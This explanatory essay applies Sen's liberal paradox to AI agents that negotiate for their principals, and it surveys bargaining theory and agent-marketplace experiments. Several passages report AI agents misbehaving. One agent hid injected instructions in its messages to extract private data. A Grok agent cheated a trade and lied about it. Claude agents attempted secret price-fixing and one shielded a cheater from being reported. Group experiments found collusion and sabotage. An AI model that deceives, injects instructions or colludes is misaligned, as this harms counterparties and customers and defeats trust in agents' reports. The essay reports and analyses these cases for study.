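Allan Gibbard had this kind of exchange in mind when he appealed to a tradition of free contract, writing that a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit" (quoted in Suzumura). But his own rule removes rights automatically, without requiring a contract. Suzumura names Harel and Nitzan as the most prominent advocates of actual exchange.

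James Buchanan, like Nozick, thought of rights as permissions to act. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* accepts that everybody may then dislike the outcome. Such an outcome gives people a reason to trade but doesn't show that the rights contradict each other. Buchanan published this reply to Sen in 1996, but Liberty Fund (2015) dates it to 1975.

### Who would enforce the deal?

Sen objected that people would have a reason to break such contracts. A signed promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't change the payoffs, so Ana and Ben each still gain 1 by posting, whatever the other does, and both will post.

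The penalty for a breach has to be above 1, and higher if some breaches go unnoticed. If only one breach in five is detected, the penalty has to be above 5. Monitoring also has to reduce each party's payoff by less than 1, because each gains only 1 from the deal.

Ana and Ben can monitor each other without extra effort because each sees whatever the other posts. Monitoring Prude and Lewd is much harder, because somebody would have to find out what Lewd reads in bed and whether Prude is really reading or just turning the pages. Sen found such policing of private life objectionable in itself, and it would be strange to defend personal rights with a contract that requires it. His objection is therefore strong for private conduct and fairly weak for conduct the other side can see anyway.

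Repeated dealings can replace the penalty if each side can see when the other breaks the deal. Suppose Ana and Ben decide every day whether to post, and each will post every day from then on if the other breaks the deal. By breaking it, Ana gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later day. If each day is followed by another with probability *p*, her expected later loss is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is at least as large as her gain when *p* is at least one half. Friends who expect to stay in touch may therefore not need the contract that strangers need when their agents meet only once.

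As described earlier, Kaushik Basu objected to waivers because Ana does better to keep her right whatever Ben does. His objection applies when each gives up the right separately, but not when they use a contract that takes effect only if both sign. If Ben signs, Ana gets 0 by signing and −1 by refusing. If he doesn't, she gets −1 either way. She therefore has nothing to lose by signing, as long as the contract binds them both.

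Whether people should be able to give up a right is a moral question. Mill thought nobody could be free to sell himself into slavery. A promise not to post photos for a month is harmless by comparison, but Ana might well regret giving Ben permanent control of her account. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *Coase theorem and exchangeable rights in non-cooperative games*, find that people in their model need binding contracts to reach an efficient result, and that it matters how long the contracts last. With temporary contracts, under certain assumptions, the distribution of rights never stabilizes. Temporary contracts let principals change their minds, but may also leave their agents trading the same rights back and forth.

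### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents may be able to do something that human negotiators can't, which is to let the other side inspect how they will decide. Suppose Ana gives her agent this rule:

*Do not post if the other agent runs this same rule. Otherwise, post.*

If Ben's agent runs the same rule, neither posts, and both principals get 0. If Ben switches to any other program, Ana's agent posts, and Ben gets −1 at best. So neither Ben nor Ana has a reason to switch. Hadfield and Koh credit this idea, called *program equilibrium*, to Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that it allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. No court is needed, because the code already includes the response to a breach.

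This version fails if Ben's programmer writes the same rule in different words, because the two texts no longer match and both agents post. Hadfield and Koh mention work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) on agents that simulate each other instead. Ana's agent could run a copy of Ben's to see what it would do, and then do the same. But if Ben's agent works the same way, each simulation starts another one, and neither agent ever decides.

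A small element of chance can stop the agents from simulating each other forever. Ana's agent could choose not to post 5% of the time without simulating Ben's agent, and otherwise simulate Ben's agent and copy its decision. If both agents work this way, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty steps on average, always with a decision not to post, which every agent in the chain copies. If Ben's agent always posts, Ana's posts 95% of the time, so Ben gets 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.9 on average, compared with the 0 he would have got by cooperating.

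Other equilibria remain. If both agents always post, neither principal gains by changing only their own agent, so Ana and Ben still have to settle on the good pair of programs. They also need to know that the program they inspected is the one that will run. This is difficult with today's agents, because they are built on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what such agents are optimising. Two copies of the same model may also behave differently if their users have given them different private instructions, and Ben's may contain things he doesn't want Ana to know.

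### Making a failed negotiation less costly

The freedom to design agents can also make bargaining worse. Hadfield and Koh cite Thomas Schelling's observation that you can gain by sending a negotiator who doesn't share your interests, typically one who is less desperate for a deal. A human with exactly the right degree of stubbornness is hard to find, but an AI agent can in principle have whatever preferences its principal chooses. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" if everybody designs their agents this way.

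In the study by Imas and colleagues, a seller can trade in a used car for $18,000, and the buyer can replace it for $22,000. Suppose two flexible agents would agree on $20,000, while a stubborn agent facing a flexible one would move the price $1,000 in its principal's favour. Two stubborn agents would never agree, so their principals would lose the $4,000 they could have shared.

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer look for ways to reduce such losses without predicting how the agents will play. By default, each principal tells an agent to play the game as well as it can. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a different set of instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the default would. The instructions can limit the agents' actions or tell them to value outcomes differently from their principals.

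The buyer and seller could agree that the car will sell for $20,000 if their agents fail to reach a deal. They would also tell both agents to bargain as if failure meant no sale.

| Agents' tactics | Gains under ordinary instructions | Gains with the agreed fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | $2,000 each | $2,000 each |
| Only the buyer's agent stubborn | Buyer $3,000, seller $1,000 | Buyer $3,000, seller $1,000 |
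| Only the seller's agent stubborn | Buyer $1,000, seller $3,000 | Buyer $1,000, seller $3,000 |
| Both stubborn | 0 each | $2,000 each |

The agents face the same stated payoffs as before, so they should choose the same tactics. The only change is that a deadlock now ends in a sale. Neither principal can lose from this, however likely a deadlock was.

The guarantee depends on the agents following the odd instruction about failure. If they took the fallback into account, being stubborn would no longer be risky, so both always would be. A buyer whose agent would have got the car for $19,000 would then pay $20,000. Either principal could also gain by secretly telling their own agent about the fallback, so each needs a way to check the other's instructions.

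A fallback price makes a failure to agree less harmful, but it also gives the agents something new to argue about. Any price between $18,000 and $22,000 is better for both than no sale, but the buyer prefers a low price and the seller a high one. In more complicated games, such an improvement may be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under certain assumptions the search is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large game.

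The idea adds little for Ana and Ben. Their assistants are certain to post, so telling both not to is a safe Pareto improvement. But this is the same deal as before, and Ana and Ben each still gain 1 by secretly giving the old instructions.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract can attach a transfer of reward to an action instead of forbidding it. In *Get It in Writing*, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let agents that learn by trial and error agree to such contracts, which commit them to give each other part of their reward under conditions fixed in advance. If the agents don't agree, they play the original game.

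Suppose the contract requires whoever posts to pay the other 1.5. If only Ana posts, she gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and Ben gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. If both post, the payments cancel and each gets −1. Whatever Ben does, Ana now does better by not posting. She gets 0 instead of −0.5 if he holds back, and −0.5 instead of −1 if he posts. The same is true of Ben, so the feed stays empty and nobody pays anything.

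Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe everything relevant and have a rich enough choice of contracts, they get the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium where each agent's plan is a best response at every stage of the game. They also tested contracts in simulations of traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource.

A contract with a high total can leave one side with almost none of the gain. Suppose only Ana's assistant may propose a contract, and Ben's can only accept or refuse. Without a deal Ben gets −1, so Ana's assistant can ask for a fee of 0.99 on top of the ban on posting. Ben's assistant accepts, leaving Ben with −0.99 and Ana with +0.99. This is not a result that both reject, but Ben may be unhappy with a contract that leaves him only 0.01 better off than no deal.

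The simulations also enforce every contract automatically. Outside the simulations, Ana and Ben need a currency that both value and a platform that can observe posting and collect the payment. A platform that hosts their photos could easily do this, but no platform could do it for a paper book on Lewd's bedside table.

### Do cheap negotiations make such deals routine?

A deal about holiday photos is worth 1 each to Ana and Ben, so it makes sense only if that gain outweighs the effort of negotiating and drafting a contract. For most people it would not. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect this to make arrangements practical that used to be attractive only in theory. This is plausible for Ana and Ben, who have one simple issue to settle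 and can each see whether the other complies.

Shahidi and colleagues also warn that making transactions easier need not make markets more efficient. Job applications have become so easy to send that many firms receive several times as many as before. Each applicant has good reason to send more, and employers have to deal with the extra applications.

In large groups, a deal can fail even if negotiation is free. Suppose 100 people each gain 1 from posting and lose 0.05 for every other person who posts. If everybody posts, each gets −3.95. They could all get 0 by agreeing not to post. But if 99 sign and one refuses, each signer gets −0.05 and the hold-out gets +1, so everyone would prefer to be the hold-out.

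The contract could be written to take effect only if all 100 people sign. But if one person refuses, the other 99 would rather make a new deal without that person than get −3.95 each with no deal, so the threat to cancel isn't credible. More people may then refuse too. As in the earlier example with this level of annoyance, the deal benefits its members as long as at least 22 remain. With exactly 22 members, each gets −3.9, barely better than no deal, while the 78 outside get −2.85 each.

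Agents that can bind themselves irrevocably could make the threat to cancel credible. But a hold-out's agent could also bind itself never to sign, and the result may then depend on which agent commits first. Faster agents would end this contest sooner, but they wouldn't make a good result more likely.

Whether the agents can reach a stable bargain also depends on who holds the rights. *The social cost problem, rights, and the (non)empty core* (Marciano, 2019) studies one polluter facing many victims. A bargain is stable if no group can do better by leaving it and making its own. Such a bargain is guaranteed only if the rights belong either to the polluter or to all the victims together. The paper also shows that a version of this stability based on the Kaldor–Hicks test, which asks whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers, requires that at least one victim have a veto.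 A victim with a veto can hold out, blocking a deal or demanding a large payment for agreeing to it.

Sometimes no stable bargain exists. Suppose three people could save 12 in total through a joint deal, but any two could save 10 by leaving out the third. If each gets 4, two of them can leave and share 10. The person left out can then offer one of them 6 to switch and keep 4 instead of getting nothing. For the joint deal to hold, every pair must get at least 10, which requires a total of 15, but there is only 12. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen raised this problem against Coase in 1981. Guzzini and Palestrini, in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, consider how reputation can discourage switching, since someone who keeps abandoning agreements becomes a less attractive partner. If software agents can switch under new names without penalty, they lose this reason to stop.

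Easy bargaining also makes threats more profitable. Suppose Ben has no interest in posting his photos but knows that posting them would leave Ana worse off by 2. His agent could threaten to post them unless she pays 1.5. If the agent can send the same threat to a thousand people in a second, Ben can profit even if only a few pay. Ana would be better off if nobody could negotiate with her.

A deal that pleases every principal can harm people who are not part of it. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated simulations, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. The sellers in such cases escape a prisoner's dilemma in which they would undercut one another, but their customers pay higher prices.

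Easier bargaining makes routine deals likely between a few identifiable parties who can observe each other's conduct and will meet again. It helps large groups much less, and it doesn't make private conduct easier to observe.

### Rules for agents that negotiate

Developers have begun to consider how their agents should treat the other side in a negotiation. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was consulting law firms. According to NDTV Profit's summary, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic wants to learn how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes, and is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Clubic notes that Anthropic declined to comment.

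Open questions include how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how far it should trust other agents. Too much trust is dangerous; Clubic reports, for example, that one of the most effective agents in an MIT competition hid instructions in its messages to extract private information from its opponents. But an agent that trusted no one would never agree to hold back first, or to anything else that depends on the other side keeping its word.

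Anthropic has also explored a signed document that would confirm an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to the *mandat* in French law, under which a person acting for someone else may not exceed the authority they were given. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent is not a legal person. Signed instructions could still help with several of the schemes above. Ana's agent could show that it has orders not to post if Ben's has the same orders, and a buyer could check that the seller's agent had not been told about the fallback price. However, a signature can't guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions.

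Certification might help with that. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* describes a September report in which Anthropic's researchers compare agents with human brokers, who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need something similar, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

A norm of fairness could work for Ana and Ben if both assistants followed it and it covered harm to the other principal as well as honest dealing. Ana's assistant could then propose an empty feed and trust Ben's to keep the agreement. But an agent that spares the other side when doing so leaves its own user worse off is no longer perfectly loyal, and users may prefer a competitor's agent that never does this. Anthropic wrote in April that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Clubic points out that until they do,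 the companies that build the agents write the rules. The French competition authority has called for open standards in this kind of commerce so that no dominant company can set those rules alone.

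## How often do current AI agents reach results that cannot be improved for everyone?

Ana's and Ben's assistants could get rid of the full feed by making a deal. Most experiments with deal-making AI agents have involved buying and selling. In these, the agents usually reach an agreement but often miss a better one. In the most detailed of these experiments, even the most successful model came close to the best available deal in only about one agreement in five.

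### Bargaining over more than the price

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate in AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated purchases. The purchases covered food orders, taxi rides, flat rentals and household goods, and the agents worked from real photos and listings. Each contract set a price and several other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length. Each agent knew how much each term was worth to its own side but not to the other. The two sides exchanged messages and complete contract proposals for up to 20 rounds, and reached a deal when both proposed the same contract.

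Changing the price only moves money between the buyer and the seller, but changing other terms can make both better off. Suppose a phone is worth $200 to a buyer and costs the seller $160. Delivery can take up to four extra days, and each extra day costs the buyer $2 in inconvenience but saves the seller $8. If they agree on $180 and no extra days, each gains $20. If they agree on $160 and all four extra days, the buyer gains 200 − 160 − 8 = $32 and the seller gains 160 − 160 + 32 = $32. The first deal is Pareto-dominated because the second is better for both, although both sides might be happy with the first.

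Liu and colleagues knew both sides' values, so they could calculate the largest total gain available. They took the setting of each term that has the highest combined value and added these values to the basic gain from trade:

*Z* = *V* − *C* + Σ (highest combined value of each term),

where *V* is what the product is worth to the buyer and *C* is what it costs the seller. For the phone, *Z* is 200 − 160 + 4 × (8 − 2) = $64. The price doesn't appear because it cancels out.

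Between one buyer and one seller, a deal is Pareto-optimal exactly when the two gains add up to *Z*. If they add up to less, the two sides can improve the other terms and then adjust the price so that both benefit. Deals that reach *Z* form the *Pareto frontier*, and Liu and colleagues counted a deal as near the frontier if its total gain was within 5% of *Z*.

They tested five models, using the same model for the buyer and the seller:

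| Model | Overall score (out of 100) | Average share of *Z*, counting failures as 0 | Negotiations that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 54% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 41% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 43% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 25.1 | 35% | 5.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 29% | 8.2% |

Among the contracts the agents agreed on, the average share of *Z* ranged from 57% for InternVL to 67% for Gemini. The phone deal at $180 would fall in this range, at 40/64, or 62.5%. Claude came near the frontier most often, in 21.2% of cases, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

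A deal can be efficient and still give one side almost everything, so Liu and colleagues measured fairness separately. They divided each side's gain by *Z* and multiplied the two shares. They counted a near-frontier deal as fair if the product was at least 0.20, which on the frontier means each side gets at least about 28% of the total. Of Claude's deals, 8.5% were both fair and efficient, compared with 8.1% of GPT-5.4's, and no model exceeded 8.9%. Claude found more efficient deals than GPT-5.4, but most of the additional ones were lopsided.

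The overall score combines efficiency, fairness and speed, so a deal that could be improved for both sides can score higher than one that couldn't. Before the small deduction for time, a deal that gives one side 95% of *Z* and the other 5% scores about 35. A deal that gives each side 30% scores about 49, even though it wastes 40% of the available gain. Gemini has the highest overall score, but it didn't necessarily reach the Pareto frontier most often.

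Some agreements were worse for one side than no deal. InternVL averages 57% of *Z* on agreed contracts but 29% across all tasks when failed and loss-making negotiations count as zero. Running out of time in 8.2% of tasks can't explain such a large drop, so many of its agreements must have left a principal worse off. In those cases an agent failed its own principal, a mistake Ana's and Ben's assistants don't make. The agents were better at spotting blatant traps. In a small additional trial, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause, such as a right to refunds for a century, and sellers running GPT-5.4 and Qwen consistently refused.

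### How demanding is this standard?

Calculating *Z* uses information that neither agent has. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary bargaining procedure can in general ensure that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. So even ideal negotiators would sometimes fall short of *Z*.

Some of the missed gains may come from agents following AgenticPay's instructions to keep their preferences confidential. It makes sense for a buyer to hide the highest price they would pay. But if the buyer's agent also hides that its principal doesn't mind waiting, the seller's agent may never suggest slower delivery. An agent told to protect its principal's price limit and talk freely about everything else might do better, and Liu and colleagues could test this with the same set-up.

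In the 120 of 160 tasks with several buyers, several sellers or both, *Z* was the largest gain that any one buyer and seller could create together. Suppose two buyers want the same phone, and the first could create a gain of $64 with the seller and the second $50. If the seller deals with the second buyer, they reach at most 78% of *Z*, however well they negotiate. Selling the phone to the first buyer instead would raise the total gain, but the second buyer would lose. So in these tasks, a deal can fall short of *Z* even if not everyone would reject it.

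The average overall score fell from 36.4 in one-to-one negotiations to 30.7 in the larger markets. The agents had more to keep track of in the larger markets, but part of the drop may come from the stricter standard. The one-to-one tasks are better evidence that agents missed gains both sides would have wanted. Gemini's average share of *Z* in these tasks was 58%, again counting failures as zero.

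Agents did better when they wrote private notes before each message, estimating the other side's price limit and tactics. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, Qwen's score fell by 3.5 points in one-to-one negotiations and by 5.7 in larger markets. A more elaborate method, in which the agent simulated its opponent, added only 1.4 points in a test on 32 tasks. These results suggest that agents need some idea of what the other side wants, but that more computation does not easily make up for missing information.

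### Trading real belongings

The principals in AgenticPay are lists of numbers, whereas Project Deal, a marketplace that Anthropic set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025, had human principals and real goods. Each participant got a budget of $100, and a Claude agent bought and sold for them on Slack without consulting them again. More than 500 items were listed, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants later met to exchange the goods.

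Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel to compare a stronger model with a weaker one. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew who had which model.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant in the real run took part in five to six. Opus also got $3.64 more on average for items that it sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

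The participants' instructions made much less difference. Some asked for friendly bargaining, and others told their agents to negotiate hard and start with a low offer. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale, the selling price or the price that buyers paid.

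A higher price for the bike helps its seller as much as it hurts its buyer, so we can't tell from prices whether both could have done better. The number of deals is more relevant, because each deal normally benefits both sides. But Opus agents may have completed more deals partly by reaching buyers before Haiku agents did, which would move gains from one participant to another without creating new ones. One could check this by comparing total gains in the all-Opus and mixed markets, using what people said they would pay or accept. Anthropic reported prices and satisfaction rather than distance from the Pareto frontier.

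Participants did not notice when they had a weaker agent. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily happen by chance. People's satisfaction with a deal is therefore a poor guide to missed gains, because they don't know what else their agent could have got.

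The participants were volunteers from one company's office, trading with colleagues. Sellers might be less generous to strangers or businesses, and the price gap between strong and weak agents would matter more for a car than for a bag of ping-pong balls. According to Clubic, OpenAI offers its "dots" agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers of certain paid plans. If better agents keep getting better prices, people who can't pay for one will tend to get worse deals than those who can.

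### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) looked more closely at what agents know about the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. After a short chat about their reading tastes, each sent a Claude agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. According to Clubic, 201 people took part.

The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their preferences. An agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls this result "surprisingly good for such a short conversation", but agents with this accuracy could still make many bad swaps.

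Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of being right about which of any two books its person prefers, that different agents' errors are independent, and that either book was equally likely to be the favourite before the chat. If two agents make a swap because each believes its own person will gain, both people gain in 0.61², or 37%, of such swaps. In 0.39², or 15%, both would rather have kept their own book, so the agents have produced a result that both principals reject, even though each agent tried to do the best for its own. The actual rate of such results was probably lower, since agents can look for swaps in which they are confident.

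Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their participants. It then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that half the agents had orders to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone got a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. On a score based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, while agents running Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running Haiku.

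A higher score doesn't always mean a book that the person likes more, because Claude's ranking often differs from the person's. The score also measures only what each agent got, while cooperative agents were also trying to keep others from leaving without a book. Their small loss may have been reasonable given that goal.

Agents that swap goods without money can also miss gains. Suppose Kim wants Lee's book, Lee wants Mo's and Mo wants Kim's, and each likes the remaining book less than their own. No two of them can make a swap that both would welcome, but a three-way trade would give each the book they want. Agents that negotiate only in pairs would miss this trade and leave everyone with the book they started with. A central program could easily find the trade if the agents gave it their rankings, but inaccurate rankings could still lead to a bad result.

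In both of Anthropic's experiments, the model mattered more than the instructions. Imas and colleagues found the opposite in their car negotiations, where instructions mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. These results may be less contradictory than they look, because the studies varied instructions in different ways. Anthropic compared broad attitudes, such as ruthless and cooperative. Participants in the car study wrote their instructions freely, so they also differed in what they told their agents to do at each stage. A clear account of the goal and the acceptable trade-offs may achieve much more than a general order to be tough.

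### Agents that can break a deal

AgenticPay treats every agreed contract as binding, and participants in Project Deal had to face their colleagues if they failed to hand over a snowboard. Ana's and Ben's assistants would have neither protection if they only exchanged promises.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that AI agents cheat in such conditions. Playground.ru's *Проект RuneBench превратил сервер в полигон для нейросетей с картельными сговорами* describes a project by the game designer Max Bittker, who connected AI models to an old version of the online game RuneScape. In one experiment, 24 agents played miners, smiths and alchemists who had to trade under the rules of a prisoner's dilemma. An agent running Grok 4.6 took armour from smiths without paying, blamed a frozen script, and rose to second place in the gold ranking. A Claude agent declined to report a cheater because the cheater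 had dealt honestly before. In another test, Claude agents playing smiths secretly tried to fix the price of ore, but one of them posted the terms in the public chat.

These stories come from a gaming website and include no rates, so we can't use them to estimate how often any model cheats. The agents were also competing for gold in a game, which may encourage behavior they would avoid when working for a customer. But the stories suggest that an assistant can't safely hold back just because another has promised to do the same.

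Even trustworthy agents can produce bad results if they coordinate badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back an answer. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-term peers with their own goals, as assistants working for different people would.

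The shared-resource experiments by Paliskara and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues are closer to Ana and Ben's problem, because one user's agent can harm other users without making any agreement with them. But the harm comes from using up something everyone needs, so it can occur even if no user has an opinion about another user's private affairs.

### What is missing from these experiments

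None of these experiments directly tests the liberal paradox. In AgenticPay, a buyer cares about the price and terms of their own purchase, and in Project Swap, a participant wants a good book to take home and doesn't mind what others read. The bargaining experiments therefore measure missed gains from trade, and their results don't necessarily apply to conflicts over what other people choose for themselves.

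If the phone's buyer and seller don't reach a deal, each keeps what they had, but if Ana's and Ben's assistants don't, both post and each principal ends up at −1. An agent that is good at finding profitable sales might still fail to see that its principal should offer to give up a right, because nothing is for sale and neither side has approached the other.

A direct test could use Ana and Ben's original payoffs. The researchers would describe their preferences to each assistant in ordinary language and give it control over only its own principal's photos. They would then vary what the assistants can do before they decide:

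| What the assistants can do | Result if both are loyal and capable | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without contact | Full feed, −1 each | An assistant holds back at its principal's expense, or makes a mistake |
| Exchange messages that bind nobody | Full feed, −1 each | The assistants keep promises that they could profitably break |
| Sign an agreement that binds both | Empty feed, 0 each | They fail to notice or accept a deal that helps both principals |

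The binding agreement is the most informative condition because if two assistants still post under it, the risk that the other side might cheat can't explain their failure to cooperate. The researchers should let the assistants make an agreement without suggesting its terms. Otherwise, they would test whether assistants can accept a good offer rather than whether they can think of one, which may be harder.

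Two assistants might leave the feed empty without any agreement because they are reluctant to post photos that somebody dislikes. This would not be a success, since each would have risked its principal's interests and been lucky that the other also held back. To detect this, the researchers could replace one assistant with a script that always posts. A loyal assistant should post against such a script. If the assistant being tested still holds back, we can infer little about its ability to cooperate from an empty feed in the main experiment.

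The test also needs a version in which posting is good for everyone. If each person loses only 0.5 from the other's photos, a full feed gives each of them +0.5, and the assistants should refuse an agreement that keeps the feed empty. An assistant that signs it anyway may have learned that restraint looks cooperative and failed to check what its principal wants.

Language models are trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognise the photo example and repeat the usual advice. A case in which Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book would better test whether the models understand the principals' preferences. The deal that helps both men requires Prude to read his copy and Lewd not to read his, so the assistants can't reach it by both choosing the more restrained action.

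To test whether personal rights affect the assistants' behavior, the researchers could keep the payoffs and change the story. In one version, Ana and Ben control their own photos. In another, two companies decide whether to put an advertisement on a shared screen. If the assistants readily agree to remove the advertisements but won't bargain over the photos, they are giving personal matters special protection. If they treat both versions alike, they are behaving as we should expect in any prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs.

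Sen's original theorem concerns a single rule that ranks outcomes for everybody, so it needs a separate test in which one assistant would control both sets of photos. The researchers would instruct it to respect each person's decision about their own photos and never to choose a result when both people prefer another. No feed meets both requirements, because Ana's and Ben's preferences form Sen's circle. The researchers would record which requirement the assistant breaks and whether it tells the users about the contradiction.

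The researchers should also test larger groups, because mild annoyance adds up. Suppose each person gains 1 from posting and loses 0.05 for every other person who posts. If everyone posts, each person ends up with +0.55 in a group of 10 but −0.95 in a group of 40. Testing both sizes with the same individual instructions would show whether assistants notice when a group is too large for everyone to post.

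The test would need many repetitions, because the same model can act differently from one run to the next. To reliably tell a 50% rate of full feeds from a 60% rate, the researchers would need about 400 runs in each condition. Runs with invented principals should come first, because they are easy to repeat and the principals' preferences are known exactly. With real participants, an assistant might misunderstand what its person wants, a problem that Project Swap found. After each run, the researchers could ask participants to rank all the possible feeds. The participants would have to agree beforehand that their photos might really go online, because few people mind a stranger's photos in a feed that nobody will see.
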